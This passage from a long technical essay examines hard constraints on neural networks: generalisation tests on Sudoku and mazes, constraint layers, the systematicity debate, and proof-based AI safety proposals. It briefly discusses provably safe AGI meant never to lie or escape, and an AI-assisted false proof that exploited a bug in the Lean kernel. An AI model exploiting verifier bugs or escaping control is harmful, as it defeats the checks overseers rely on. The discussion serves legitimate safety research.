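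Small specialized networks have come much closer to passing the test. AKOrN reached 94.4 percent on the same harder boards when *C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) kept its most confident attempt instead of the one with the lowest energy. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller network in which each cell exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours. This network solved 66.1 percent of the boards in one attempt and 98.5 percent, just short of passing, when the most confident of 2,048 attempts counted.

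*Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score, with a network that solved 99.9 percent of a collection of very hard puzzles. However, the training puzzles came from the same collection, so this did not test distribution shift. The network also let each cell exchange information only with cells in its row, column or box. Its design therefore specifies which cells the rules connect, but not that their digits must differ.

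The strongest challenge to *Position* comes from a network that Etcheverry and colleagues trained on 9-by-9 mazes. It scored 100.0 percent on 1,000 test mazes of 201 by 201, which have about 500 times the area. The network's design enforces part of the constraint by preventing it from altering the walls, but does not force the marked squares to form a connected path. The result shows that a network can learn to satisfy a constraint far outside its training data. It does not quite refute *Position*, because that paper's argument concerns problems that are much harder to solve than to check, and finding a path through a maze takes little computation.

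Success under one shift in the data is weak evidence of success under another. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), a network trained only on 9-by-9 Sudokus solved none of the 16-by-16 or 25-by-25 puzzles. Etcheverry and colleagues' method also did much worse when both the input board and the output solution were pictures. After training on easy puzzles, that version solved 87.8 percent of easy puzzles but only 18.9 percent of hard ones.

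Repeated use can also make a benchmark with shifted data less informative. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) chose training settings by accuracy on the harder Sudoku boards, so the boards no longer measure how well a system performs on data its designers did not prepare for. Registering the test in advance would help only if designers also kept the shifted data out of the choice of training settings.

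The voting results count against a further claim in *Position*, that extra computation provides no way to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Keeping the most confident of many attempts could not raise accuracy so much if confidence were unrelated to correctness. In *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026) also found that failed attempts tended to end with high uncertainty in the networks they examined. But this is only a tendency, whereas a program can check a finished Sudoku conclusively in under a microsecond.

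### Noise and deliberate attacks

Random noise and deliberate attacks can have very different effects. Miyato and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-18, classified 94.4 percent of clean images correctly, and 81.5 percent of images with common corruptions such as noise and blur. Its accuracy fell to zero when an attack program chose small changes to cause errors. One version of AKOrN scored 88.9 percent on clean images, 83.0 percent on corrupted images and 58.9 percent under attack.

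These tests involved no logical rule, but they matter for soft constraints. If a network satisfies a rule only because of its training, then satisfying the rule is learned behaviour, like classifying an image correctly, and an attacker can look for changes to the image that make the network's output break the rule.

With the maximum rule as a final layer, no change to the image can produce the output "pedestrian, no stop". An attacker who wants the car to drive on must push the pedestrian, red-light and "stop" values below the threshold. This is at least as hard as suppressing "stop" alone, so the layer may offer some protection. But if the attack succeeds, the output is "no pedestrian, no red light, no stop", which satisfies the rule, so checking the rule would not reveal the attack.

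Noise inside a solver, unlike noise in its input, can help. The Sudoku network of Drozdova and colleagues worked best when random numbers replaced the values in every cell except those with given digits after each step. It solved 99.9 percent of the puzzles with this noise and 49.4 percent without it, because the randomness helps it escape wrong partial solutions. Changing the given digits at random would not help, since that changes the puzzle.

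### Changing the rules without retraining

Sometimes the rules change as well as the data. A network that learned its rules from solved examples then needs new examples, whereas a system with written rules only needs those rules edited. Yang and colleagues adapted NeurASP to Anti-knight Sudoku, in which equal digits may not be a chess knight's move apart, by adding one line to the written rules. They added two lines for Sudoku-X, which forbids repeated digits on the two main diagonals. The same network read the digits in both cases.

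The solver also needed only a new rule for Offset Sudoku, but the boards are in colour. The new rule did not help the network read them, so the researchers had to retrain it. The network needed 70 coloured boards to read the digits perfectly.

The sequence models of De Smet and colleagues also let a designer change the constraints after training. In one example, a game, a rule keeps the player safe from a monster at every step. The rule is separate from the networks that locate the player and the monster in the image, so the designer can adapt it to a new situation. In a compiled layer such as CASPER, the designer would have to compile the new rules first.

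A language model can receive a new rule at any time in the user's prompt. Each Sudoku-Bench puzzle tests this ability. But the model can ignore or misapply a rule in its prompt, so the rule is not a hard constraint.

New rules can also reveal misread concepts, as in the ambulance example. Marconato and colleagues point to the same danger in continual learning, where a system learns tasks one after another. Its predictions may satisfy the rules of each new task and still be wrong because it misread concepts in an earlier one.

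### An experiment to separate the two questions

A useful experiment needs a task with many valid outputs, only a few of which are right. The Warcraft maps meet this requirement because a path can cross the map without having the lowest cost. A program that always followed the top edge and then the right edge would return a valid path on every map, under any shift, but rarely the lowest-cost one.

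Researchers could train a plain network and a second network with a penalty for invalid paths. They could then test the plain network both with and without a constraint layer, so that the layer is the only difference between those two systems. Each system would face several kinds of shift:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Appearance | New artwork for the same terrain |
| Combinations | Mixtures of terrain missing from the training maps |
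| Deliberate attack | Small changes to the image chosen to raise the cost of the path |
| The rule | Diagonal moves become illegal |

For each shift, the researchers would record how often the path is valid, how often it has the lowest cost, and how accurately the network identifies the terrain. They would fix every setting before seeing the shifted maps. The system with the layer should score 100 percent on validity, so its score mainly tests whether the software works and the layer contains the current rule.

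If the share of lowest-cost paths falls less with the layer than without it when the data change, enforcing the constraint also helps the system keep finding correct paths. If the share falls as much either way, the constraint only keeps the paths valid.

The researchers should also count how often the layer corrects the network. Without the layer, engineers can detect a change in the data from a sudden rise in invalid paths, and they need no labels to do so. The layer removes invalid paths from the output, but a log of its corrections would still show the rise.

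## Whether a symbolic output filter makes a system's cognition classical

A filter or constraint layer makes a neural network's outputs follow explicit rules, so it may seem to turn the network into what cognitive scientists call a classical system, one that thinks by applying rules to symbols. The debate about what such a system requires dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks could not explain a basic feature of human thought.

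### Two conditions and systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical architecture by two conditions:

- Its representations have constituent structure. A complex representation contains simpler ones as parts, and its meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. For example, "A and B" contains "A".
- Its processes are sensitive to that structure. For example, one operation can take any expression of the form "P and Q" and derive P, however complicated P is.

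A network can draw the same inference without meeting either condition. For example, a node labelled "A and B" might activate another node labelled "A". Neither node contains the other, and swapping their labels would not change how the network runs. A system that stores well-formed expressions is classical only if the structure of those expressions causes its behaviour.

Their main argument concerns systematicity, which means that a mind that can think some thoughts can also think structurally related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised an English phrase book might know only one of these sentences, but a native speaker who knows one always knows the other. A classical mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, so it can normally think both if it can think either. A network may be able to represent both,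 but the general theory of networks also allows networks that can represent only one.

An engineer could decide to build only networks that can represent both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that it is "not enough just to stipulate systematicity", because a theory of the mind must also specify a mechanism that ensures it. They accept that a network could implement a classical architecture, as a computer's circuits run a program.

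### Kautz's taxonomy and four designs

Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church". The computer scientist Henry Kautz divided it into six types in a 2020 lecture, which Kokel (2020) summarised in *The 6 Types of Neuro-Symbolic Systems*.

| Kautz's type | How the parts connect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network takes in symbols and returns symbols | A language model |
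| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network | A Go program whose search uses a network to judge positions |
| 3 | A network turns raw input into symbols for a reasoning program | NeurASP |
| 4 | Symbolic knowledge supplies a network's training data | A network trained on equations with their solutions |
| 5 | Rules shape the network itself | Logic tensor networks |
| 6 | A network contains a symbolic reasoner | Mostly a goal for future work |

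The taxonomy sorts systems by how their parts connect, which does not determine whether they are classical. A language model's input and output are symbols, but its words could be like the labels on Fodor and Pylyshyn's nodes. A network followed by a checker has much the same layout as a network followed by a solver, although only the solver computes the answer.

The next table therefore ranks four designs by how much the symbolic part contributes to the answer, from least to most.

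| Design | What the network does | What the symbolic part does | What could be classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for finished outputs | Writes the whole answer | Accepts or rejects it | The checker |
| Token blocking | Proposes each token after reading the text so far | Removes tokens that cannot lead to a valid text | The parser |
| Constraint layer used in training | Produces scores and learns from the corrected ones | Corrects the scores | The compiler that prepares the rules |
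| Solver | Reads symbols from the input | Derives the answer | All the reasoning after perception |

The solver is the easiest of the four designs to classify. In NeurASP, the same Sudoku rules apply to every digit and cell, so a solver that can reason about a 3 above a 5 can also reason about a 5 above a 3. The solver therefore meets both conditions, regardless of how the network that reads the digits works.

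### The argument against the filter

The argument that a filter does not make a system's cognition classical has three premises:

1. The filter is classical.
2. The process that produces candidate outputs works as it did before.
3. The system's cognition belongs to that process.

If all three are true, the filter is classical but lies outside the system's cognition. The network itself could still be classical if training led it to implement classical operations, but that would be a result of the training rather than the filter.

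A symbolic output filter is not always classical, though that can be conceded for the sake of argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A filter could enforce this language with the rule "name, relation, name" or with a list of the four sentences. Both filters accept the same outputs, so they give the same guarantee. But only the rule explains why the four sentences belong together, since a list could just as easily leave one out.

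Compiled constraint layers are a borderline case. The compiler works on the structure of the formula, but the finished layer may just apply a fixed set of additions and multiplications to numbers that people have labelled "pedestrian" and "stop". A system can therefore satisfy a hard constraint on every output without any classical process at run time.

### Random text behind a perfect grammar checker

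A thought experiment tests the idea that cognition belongs to whatever produces the candidates. A generator draws three words at random from "John", "Mary" and "loves". Four of the 27 possible strings are sentences, and a perfect grammar checker discards the rest, so the system returns a sentence after about seven attempts on average.

Every output is grammatical, and "John loves Mary" appears as often as "Mary loves John". The outputs look perfectly systematic, but the generator has no grammar and no thoughts about John or Mary, and adding the checker has not given it either.

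The checker's rule, "name, verb, name", explains why both sentences appear. Fodor and Pylyshyn ask for this kind of explanation, but the rule explains only which strings are well formed. They also expect reasoning to be systematic, so a mind that can infer P from "P and Q" should be able to infer it from "P and Q and R". If told that John loves Mary and asked who loves Mary, this system would be just as likely to return "Mary loves John" as the right answer.

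If a stricter checker accepted only a correct solution to a given Sudoku, the random generator would eventually produce one, after an enormous search. The generator still contributes only candidates, so any reasoning in this system must come from the checker or from the search as a whole. This is a counterexample to the third premise as a general claim.

In practice, the network does most of the selecting. If a language model writes valid text 98 percent of the time, a checker rejects only one output in 50 and has little influence on the rest. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. By that standard, a trained network contributes the ability that the random generator lacks, which is to find valid outputs without such a search.

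### Block's lookup machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a different reason to care about how a system produces its outputs. In his thought experiment, programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with the whole conversation so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.

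The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He considers the objection that the list would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour.

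The machine could also satisfy any output constraint, because the programmers could leave out every conversation that violates the constraint. Valid outputs therefore do not prove that the machine uses classical processing, or that the machine itself does any thinking.

Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but the skill belongs to his opponents. A filter that blocks a dangerous pairing of medicines is similar, because the knowledge that the pairing is dangerous came from whoever wrote the rule.

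This comparison has limits because Block allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own. A general-purpose solver is a better candidate for this than a list of forbidden pairs. He also argues that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. His argument supports the view that internal processes matter, but not that only classical processes count as thinking.

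### The whole system as the thinker

Another reply is that the thinker is the whole system, including the filter. This resembles the "systems reply" to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who does not understand Chinese answers questions in it by following written rules. The systems reply holds that the man is only one part of a larger system that does understand Chinese. Similarly, the network produces candidates, but the network and filter together produce the answers.

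Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions do not forbid treating the network and its output checker as one system, but doing so does not change how either part works. If the checker only examines finished outputs, the combined system is a hybrid rather than classical as a whole, because an unchanged network still writes the answer and the checker, which may be classical, only accepts or rejects it.

The checker also cannot supply systematicity that the network lacks. If the network can produce "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John", rejecting outputs will not produce the missing sentence. The checker could make the outputs symmetrical only by blocking "John loves Mary".

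### How feedback and training change the network

The premise that the filter does not change how candidates are produced holds for a checker that only rejects finished outputs. It is weaker for token blocking, because each permitted token becomes part of the network's input for the next one. In the earlier TypeScript example, blocking one function name changed the rest of the program.

But this feedback changes the network's input without changing its basic operations. The parser may represent the program as nested parts, but the model receives only the resulting text. Similarly, a person whose editor keeps deleting words will write different sentences but still form them with the same grammar.

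Training through a constraint layer changes the network's parameters, so the premise that the network stays the same is false here. It is unclear whether these changes make the network more classical. In the Warcraft test, training with the CASPER layer brought no benefit once the layer was removed, so the network seems to have relied on the layer to enforce the rule. Training with the semantic loss did lead a network to produce far more valid grid paths on its own, but better outputs alone do not prove that the network represents a path as a structure made of parts.

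*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between structure-sensitive processing and compositional representations. Researchers can test for structure-sensitive processing by giving a network a wide range of unfamiliar inputs, but to test for compositional representations, they need to be able to inspect the network's internal workings.

### Human thought as a generator with a checker

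People also produce ideas quickly and then reject some of them. Sun's *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models* describes a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Evans in which a fast, automatic system supplies a default response unless a slower, deliberate system intervenes. If human cognition works like this and is still classical, a network with a filter might be classical too.

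Sun considers this picture too simple. Deliberate thinking can be active from the start, intuition can be slow, and the two interact in complex ways. His model of the mind, Clarion, uses both neural and symbolic representations throughout.

Even if the picture were right, the comparison would give little support to the claim that an output filter makes a system's cognition classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence concerns which thoughts people can have, not only which ones they approve. If intuition could produce the thought that John loves the girl but deliberation had to supply the thought that the girl loves John, deliberation would be generating thoughts as well as checking them. A solver that can propose its own answers would be a closer artificial counterpart to deliberation than a filter.

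### Constituent structure without systematicity

A classical architecture may not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's example of a machine that builds sentences from the words "John", "Mary", "Jane", "loves", "hates" and "fears". The machine's program can write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the same sentences with the names reversed, so its abilities are not systematic even though its sentences have constituent structure.

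A symbolic filter can make a system's abilities less systematic, as happened with the TypeScript decoder. The decoder did not support calls to functions defined later in the program, so it accepted programs in which the second function called the first but blocked programs in which the first called the second, although TypeScript allows both.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that classical systems are systematic "by default". To block some combinations, a designer has to complicate the grammar with a rule about which names can come first. In *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, Aizawa (2020) gives some support for this reply. A mind that builds its thoughts from parts would lose both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" if it lost the concept of John, whereas a mind that stores each thought as a single unstructured symbol could lose one without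 affecting the other.

However, Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, argues that classical and network theories both need arbitrary extra assumptions to account for systematicity. He compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky, and to explain this Ptolemy had to add an assumption that tied their motion to the Sun's. Copernicus needed no extra assumption, because in his system both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does.

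Eponon and colleagues extend the comparison to modern AI. They regard step-by-step prompting and training on human feedback as corrections added to an unchanged architecture. An output filter also fits this description. This is a serious objection to a filter as part of a theory of the mind, but a weak one to a filter as engineering, since a car's brakes are useful even though they don't follow from the theory of engines.

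It may be unclear what a classical architecture predicts. *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture* argues that only some reasonable definitions of systematicity follow from classical architecture. Its example is modus tollens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". According to the paper, classical architectures do not entail the definition that fits how people handle this inference. A filter that enforced every valid inference equally well could therefore make a system more logical but less like a human mind.

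### Whether the 1988 challenge still stands

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a standard network could meet the challenge after training on many small artificial languages. Invented words stood for coloured discs or for operations such as "repeat three times", and the network had to interpret new combinations from a few examples.

Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used a set of operations from training with only the names and colours changed. The network could therefore have relied partly on memory. On its three worst test languages, it answered only 41 to 54 percent of the questions correctly. In one, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "three times".

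Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on 100 randomly generated expressions, varying which words stood for which colours. It was always right on 51 of them and always wrong on 25. It could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, the range used in training, but not once or nine times. When they retrained it without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those either.

These results count against the claim that this training method produces systematic behaviour. They are weak evidence about language models in general, because the network was small and specialised. The only large model in the comparison was GPT-4, from 2023, which scored 58 percent on Lake and Baroni's task.

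Goodale and Mascarenhas also interpret the challenge as a demand to explain why all minds of a certain kind have related abilities, so even a network with perfect scores would need such an explanation. An output filter cannot provide one for the network behind it, though the network's internal workings might.

### Consequences for reliability

None of this affects the guarantee that a filter's outputs satisfy its constraint. The proof applies equally to a language model, a random generator and Block's machine, so engineers can rely on it without deciding whether the filtered system thinks.

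Systematicity would give engineers a reason to expect that success in tested cases will carry over to related, untested ones. A systematic driving system that correctly interprets "the cyclist is behind the bus" should also be able to represent "the bus is behind the cyclist". A filter justifies this expectation only for the properties it checks.

One of Goodale and Mascarenhas's test expressions, with ordinary words in place of the invented ones, reads "red surround blue after blue thrice". The right answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave that answer in 46 percent of cases, or 70 percent if a second possible reading also counts. Its wrong answers were also rows of coloured discs, so a filter that checked only the format would have accepted them. A filter that could work out the right row would make the network unnecessary for this task.

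Classical reasoning does not ensure correct answers either. A solver with a wrong rule will apply it to every case that fits. Its mistakes may be easier to trace, though, because a faulty rule produces the same kind of error each time.

Engineers can test for systematicity by turning the filter off and giving the network matched pairs, such as the cyclist behind the bus and the bus behind the cyclist. Suppose it gets 90 percent of each kind right. If the two results were independent, it would get exactly one right in 18 percent of pairs. A rate near zero would suggest that the two abilities are linked, while a rate near 18 percent would mean that success on one barely predicts success on the other.

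## The argument from hard constraints to trustworthy behaviour

A hard constraint guarantees that every output satisfies a formula. Trusting a system means relying on it to behave well in the world, including in situations nobody has tested. Getting from the guarantee to the trust takes five premises:

1. People can write down the property that matters as a constraint.
2. The symbols track the world, so "pedestrian" is true when a pedestrian is there.
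3. The enforcement is exact, so no forbidden output gets through.
4. The assumptions about the environment hold, such as how well the brakes work.
5. The written properties together cover everything people care about.

The first premise concerns a single property, for example whether the formula for "stop" matches what people mean by stopping. Even if every formula is right, the list of properties may be incomplete, which is what the fifth premise concerns. For example, a car that stops for every pedestrian can still stop on a railway crossing if no constraint forbids it.

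### What a proof can establish

| Premise | What a proof can contribute | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Property written down | The rules are consistent, and certain things follow from them | People's judgement of examples |
| Symbols track the world | No other reading fits the rules and the training data | Tests on representative, labelled data |
| Exact enforcement | Every output satisfies the formula | Working hardware and a sound proof checker |
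| Environment as assumed | What follows if the assumptions hold | Measurements, and monitoring in use |
| Full coverage | Whether the existing rules already imply a proposed new one | Accident reports and a search for missing harms |

Exact enforcement is the only premise that a proof can largely settle, and even then people have to trust the program that checks the proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It exploited a bug in the kernel, the small program that checks proofs written in the language Lean. According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers issued a fix an hour after the report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a second, independent checker did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and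 an unrelated bug in the second checker.

Such bugs are a small risk compared with the chance that one of the other premises is false. Suppose engineers have proved exact enforcement and are 95 percent confident in each of the other four premises. The chance that all four hold is about 81 percent if they are independent and could be as low as 80 percent if they are not, and a better proof of enforcement would not raise that chance.

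### Checking outputs where rules exist

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) take the most modest position in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, the position paper behind the Sudoku comparison of SATNet and NeurASP. They argue for putting symbolic methods first only where rules can be specified and easily checked, and where breaking them has serious consequences.

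The design is a version of generate-and-check. When the checker rejects the network's answer, it lists the errors, such as the same digit in two cells of one row, so that the network can try again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a solver takes over, so the system never returns an answer that breaks the rules.

This argument for exact enforcement assumes that people can write the rules down, and it does not establish that the network reads the right symbols from its input. Kong and colleagues credit NeurASP with perfect constraint satisfaction only "given perceived inputs".

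The evidence from other fields is weaker. In a delivery-routing problem, checking and refinement cut the share of infeasible routes from 38.22 to 0.03 percent, an impressive reduction that still leaves some infeasible routes. For code, 91 percent of programs are listed as certified, but this means only that they passed tests.

Kong and colleagues answer the objection that real constraints are messy by arguing that partial certification is better than none. In drug discovery, for instance, a system can enforce the known rules of chemical bonding and let a network estimate toxicity. That is a good reason to enforce the known rules. But a molecule can obey all of them and still be poisonous, so the guarantee does not cover toxicity, which matters most to patients.

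*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) pairs a language model with external critics. The model proposes a plan, such as a sequence of moves for stacking blocks. "Hard" critics check that each step is possible and that the plan reaches the goal, while "soft" critics comment on matters such as style. The model revises the plan until every hard critic accepts it. In one test, this raised success at stacking blocks to 82 percent within 15 rounds. The language models in these tests are long out of date, but the guarantee that an accepted plan has passed every hard critic's checks does not depend on their ability.

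The argument depends on the critics, which rely on a description of what each action does. Language models can draft this description, but human experts have to approve it once for each kind of task. If the description lists a truck's capacity as ten crates when the truck holds only eight, the critics will approve a plan to load ten.

Kambhampati and colleagues compare their system to NASA mission planning, where each critic can at best declare "no objection" from its own perspective. A plan can pass every critic and still fail for a reason none of them checks.

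### Guarantees about AI systems at large

The much more ambitious proposal in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is to run powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would not run anything else. People who want an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" would impose those requirements and run only versions that provably meet them. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

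They do not expect the finished code to be a neural network. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small example of the alternative. Researchers automatically turned a network's learned method for adding numbers into Python code, then used Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition is an easy target because everyone agrees on the right answer.

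A proof rules out only what the specification describes. Tegmark and Omohundro leave the specification to humans, with help from AI, and suggest starting with simple requirements, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But a simple requirement can achieve little. They report that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000, and a proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would have made it no safer.

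Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept bounds on the probability of harm as well as outright proofs. In their framework, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows how far the system meets the specification in the modelled world. Without a world model, a verifier can prove only relations between inputs and outputs, such as "if the pedestrian value is high, so is the stop value", and not whether the car hits anyone.

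### Whether people can specify the world

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the most serious threats. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk published by FAR.AI, says one such proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". To prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make anything harmful, engineers would need to know how every possible sequence could affect the human body. They would also have to show that the machine in the laboratory matches the design in the proof.

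Part of this dispute is about which property to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens one of the easier goals. A program can meet that goal by comparing each order with a list of forbidden sequences, without a model of the body. The critics' objection applies in full to the different requirement that the synthesiser never make anything harmful.

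Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This argument is sound, but it requires a very small ε when there are many steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so a 99 percent guarantee for that hour needs an ε below about one in 3.6 million. Someone also has to justify that number with evidence.

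A second reply is that an AI system capable of taking control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. But people may be unable to inspect a model encoded in a network's parameters, and a system can also do great harm without predicting the effects of its actions. The strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Engineers can then test these assumptions, though they may still be false.

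*Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, raises a different problem. It argues that most software has no coherent specification to verify it against. Compilers and cryptographic libraries are exceptions, because their designers and users broadly agree on what they should do. PDF readers are more typical. Each repairs faulty files in its own way so that users can open them, and for most files in a large collection nobody can say whether the file is valid. Galois spent several years on a formal PDF specification, which ended up describing neither how real readers behave nor how they should. An article in Communications of the ACM likewise calls specification the "Achilles' heel" of formal verification, partly because specifications keep changing.

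### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the main obstacle to proofs about software was the labour they required. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann predicted that AI would greatly reduce this labour, because a checker rejects every invalid proof and the AI can try again.

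Much of this has already happened. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. In another talk, de Moura describes a project, announced in April 2026, to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports that Anthropic has used AI to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

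The same post shows that a correct proof can prove the wrong statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with theorems accompanied by Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but readers who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

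Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, now has an AI-written Lean proof. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena says the strongest evidence that these definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded, presumably because most mistakes in them would have made the theorem false.

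This reassurance does not apply to safety specifications. Mathematicians already accepted the classification as true, so a successful proof suggests that the formal statement matches it. A safety specification with a gap is usually easier to prove than a complete one, so a successful proof is little evidence that the specification is right.

AI can also help write specifications. Kleppmann expects it to translate between formal and ordinary language and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable, although many model-written specifications have turned out to accept wrong programs. One study found that the reliability of model-written specifications depended on how the specification was structured and not on the language. The later *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) evaluates a way of checking specifications that takes less effort, by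 comparing them with recordings of the running system. But the recordings include any faults in the software's behaviour, so a specification can match them perfectly and still describe the wrong behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For example, if a car counts as stopped below 2 km/h under one specification but only when its wheels are still under the other, the AI could show the designer a car creeping towards a child at 1.5 km/h. Galois notes that even Claude can't tell people what to want, so the designer still has to choose between the two specifications.

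Dalrymple's own research programme, Safeguarded AI, has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA then dropped a plan to invest in specialised AI systems and put more into its general toolkit, because AI had improved faster than expected (ARIA, 2025). ARIA later announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that work on applications would shift from physical systems to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

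These changes direct effort to areas where specifications are easier to write, though they do not show that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes AI-written verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

### A list of forbidden drug pairs

Suppose a hospital's software recommends medicines, and a list forbids certain pairs, such as warfarin and aspirin, which together can cause severe bleeding. Each entry becomes a logical formula that is false when both drugs are prescribed. A prescription of ten drugs contains only 45 pairs, so a program can check it almost instantly and refuse it if any pair is on the list.

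Here the property is easy to write down and to enforce exactly. Matching the symbols to the drugs a patient takes needs more care. The software has to recognise different brand names for the same ingredient, and it has no record of aspirin bought at a supermarket. Hospitals can find such errors by auditing records and asking patients, but a proof about the list cannot reveal them.

Coverage fails if the claim is that the prescriptions are safe. The list leaves out doses, allergies and dangers that arise only when three drugs combine, and an empty prescription passes even if the patient urgently needs treatment. The list can also be too strict. Doctors sometimes prescribe warfarin and aspirin together on purpose, so the software needs an override, and the guarantee does not cover prescriptions that use it.

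The argument supports the narrower claim that, without an override, the software never recommends a listed pair among the drugs on record. Pharmacists can then spend their time looking for other mistakes.

### A car's braking distance

A braking rule depends much more on the environment. Let v be the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act, μ the grip between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The stopping distance is

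d = vt + v² / (2μg)

and the rule is that d must never exceed the clear distance ahead. The table assumes a delay of half a second and typical values for grip.

| Road | Grip (μ) | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed with 30 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 21 m | 62 km/h |
| Wet | 0.4 | 32 m | 49 km/h |
| Icy | 0.1 | 105 m | 26 km/h |

The formula expresses the property well, and a controller can enforce it exactly. As with a shield, the guarantee holds only if the assumed grip is right, and assuming ice everywhere would make the car drive very slowly on dry streets. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check the assumptions during the drive and switch to a backup system with fewer rules when an assumption fails. Like the repair of a shield's rules, the switch may come too late if the monitors detect ice only once the car skids.

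The car also has to detect the obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues note that extra sensors help greatly if their failures are independent, but a camera and a radar may both miss the same object, just as layered checks can all miss the same harm.

Road tests can supply some of the missing evidence, but they take a lot of driving. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles without a human intervention would suggest that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. However, a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of passing that test. Ruling out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that the result may stop being valid if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

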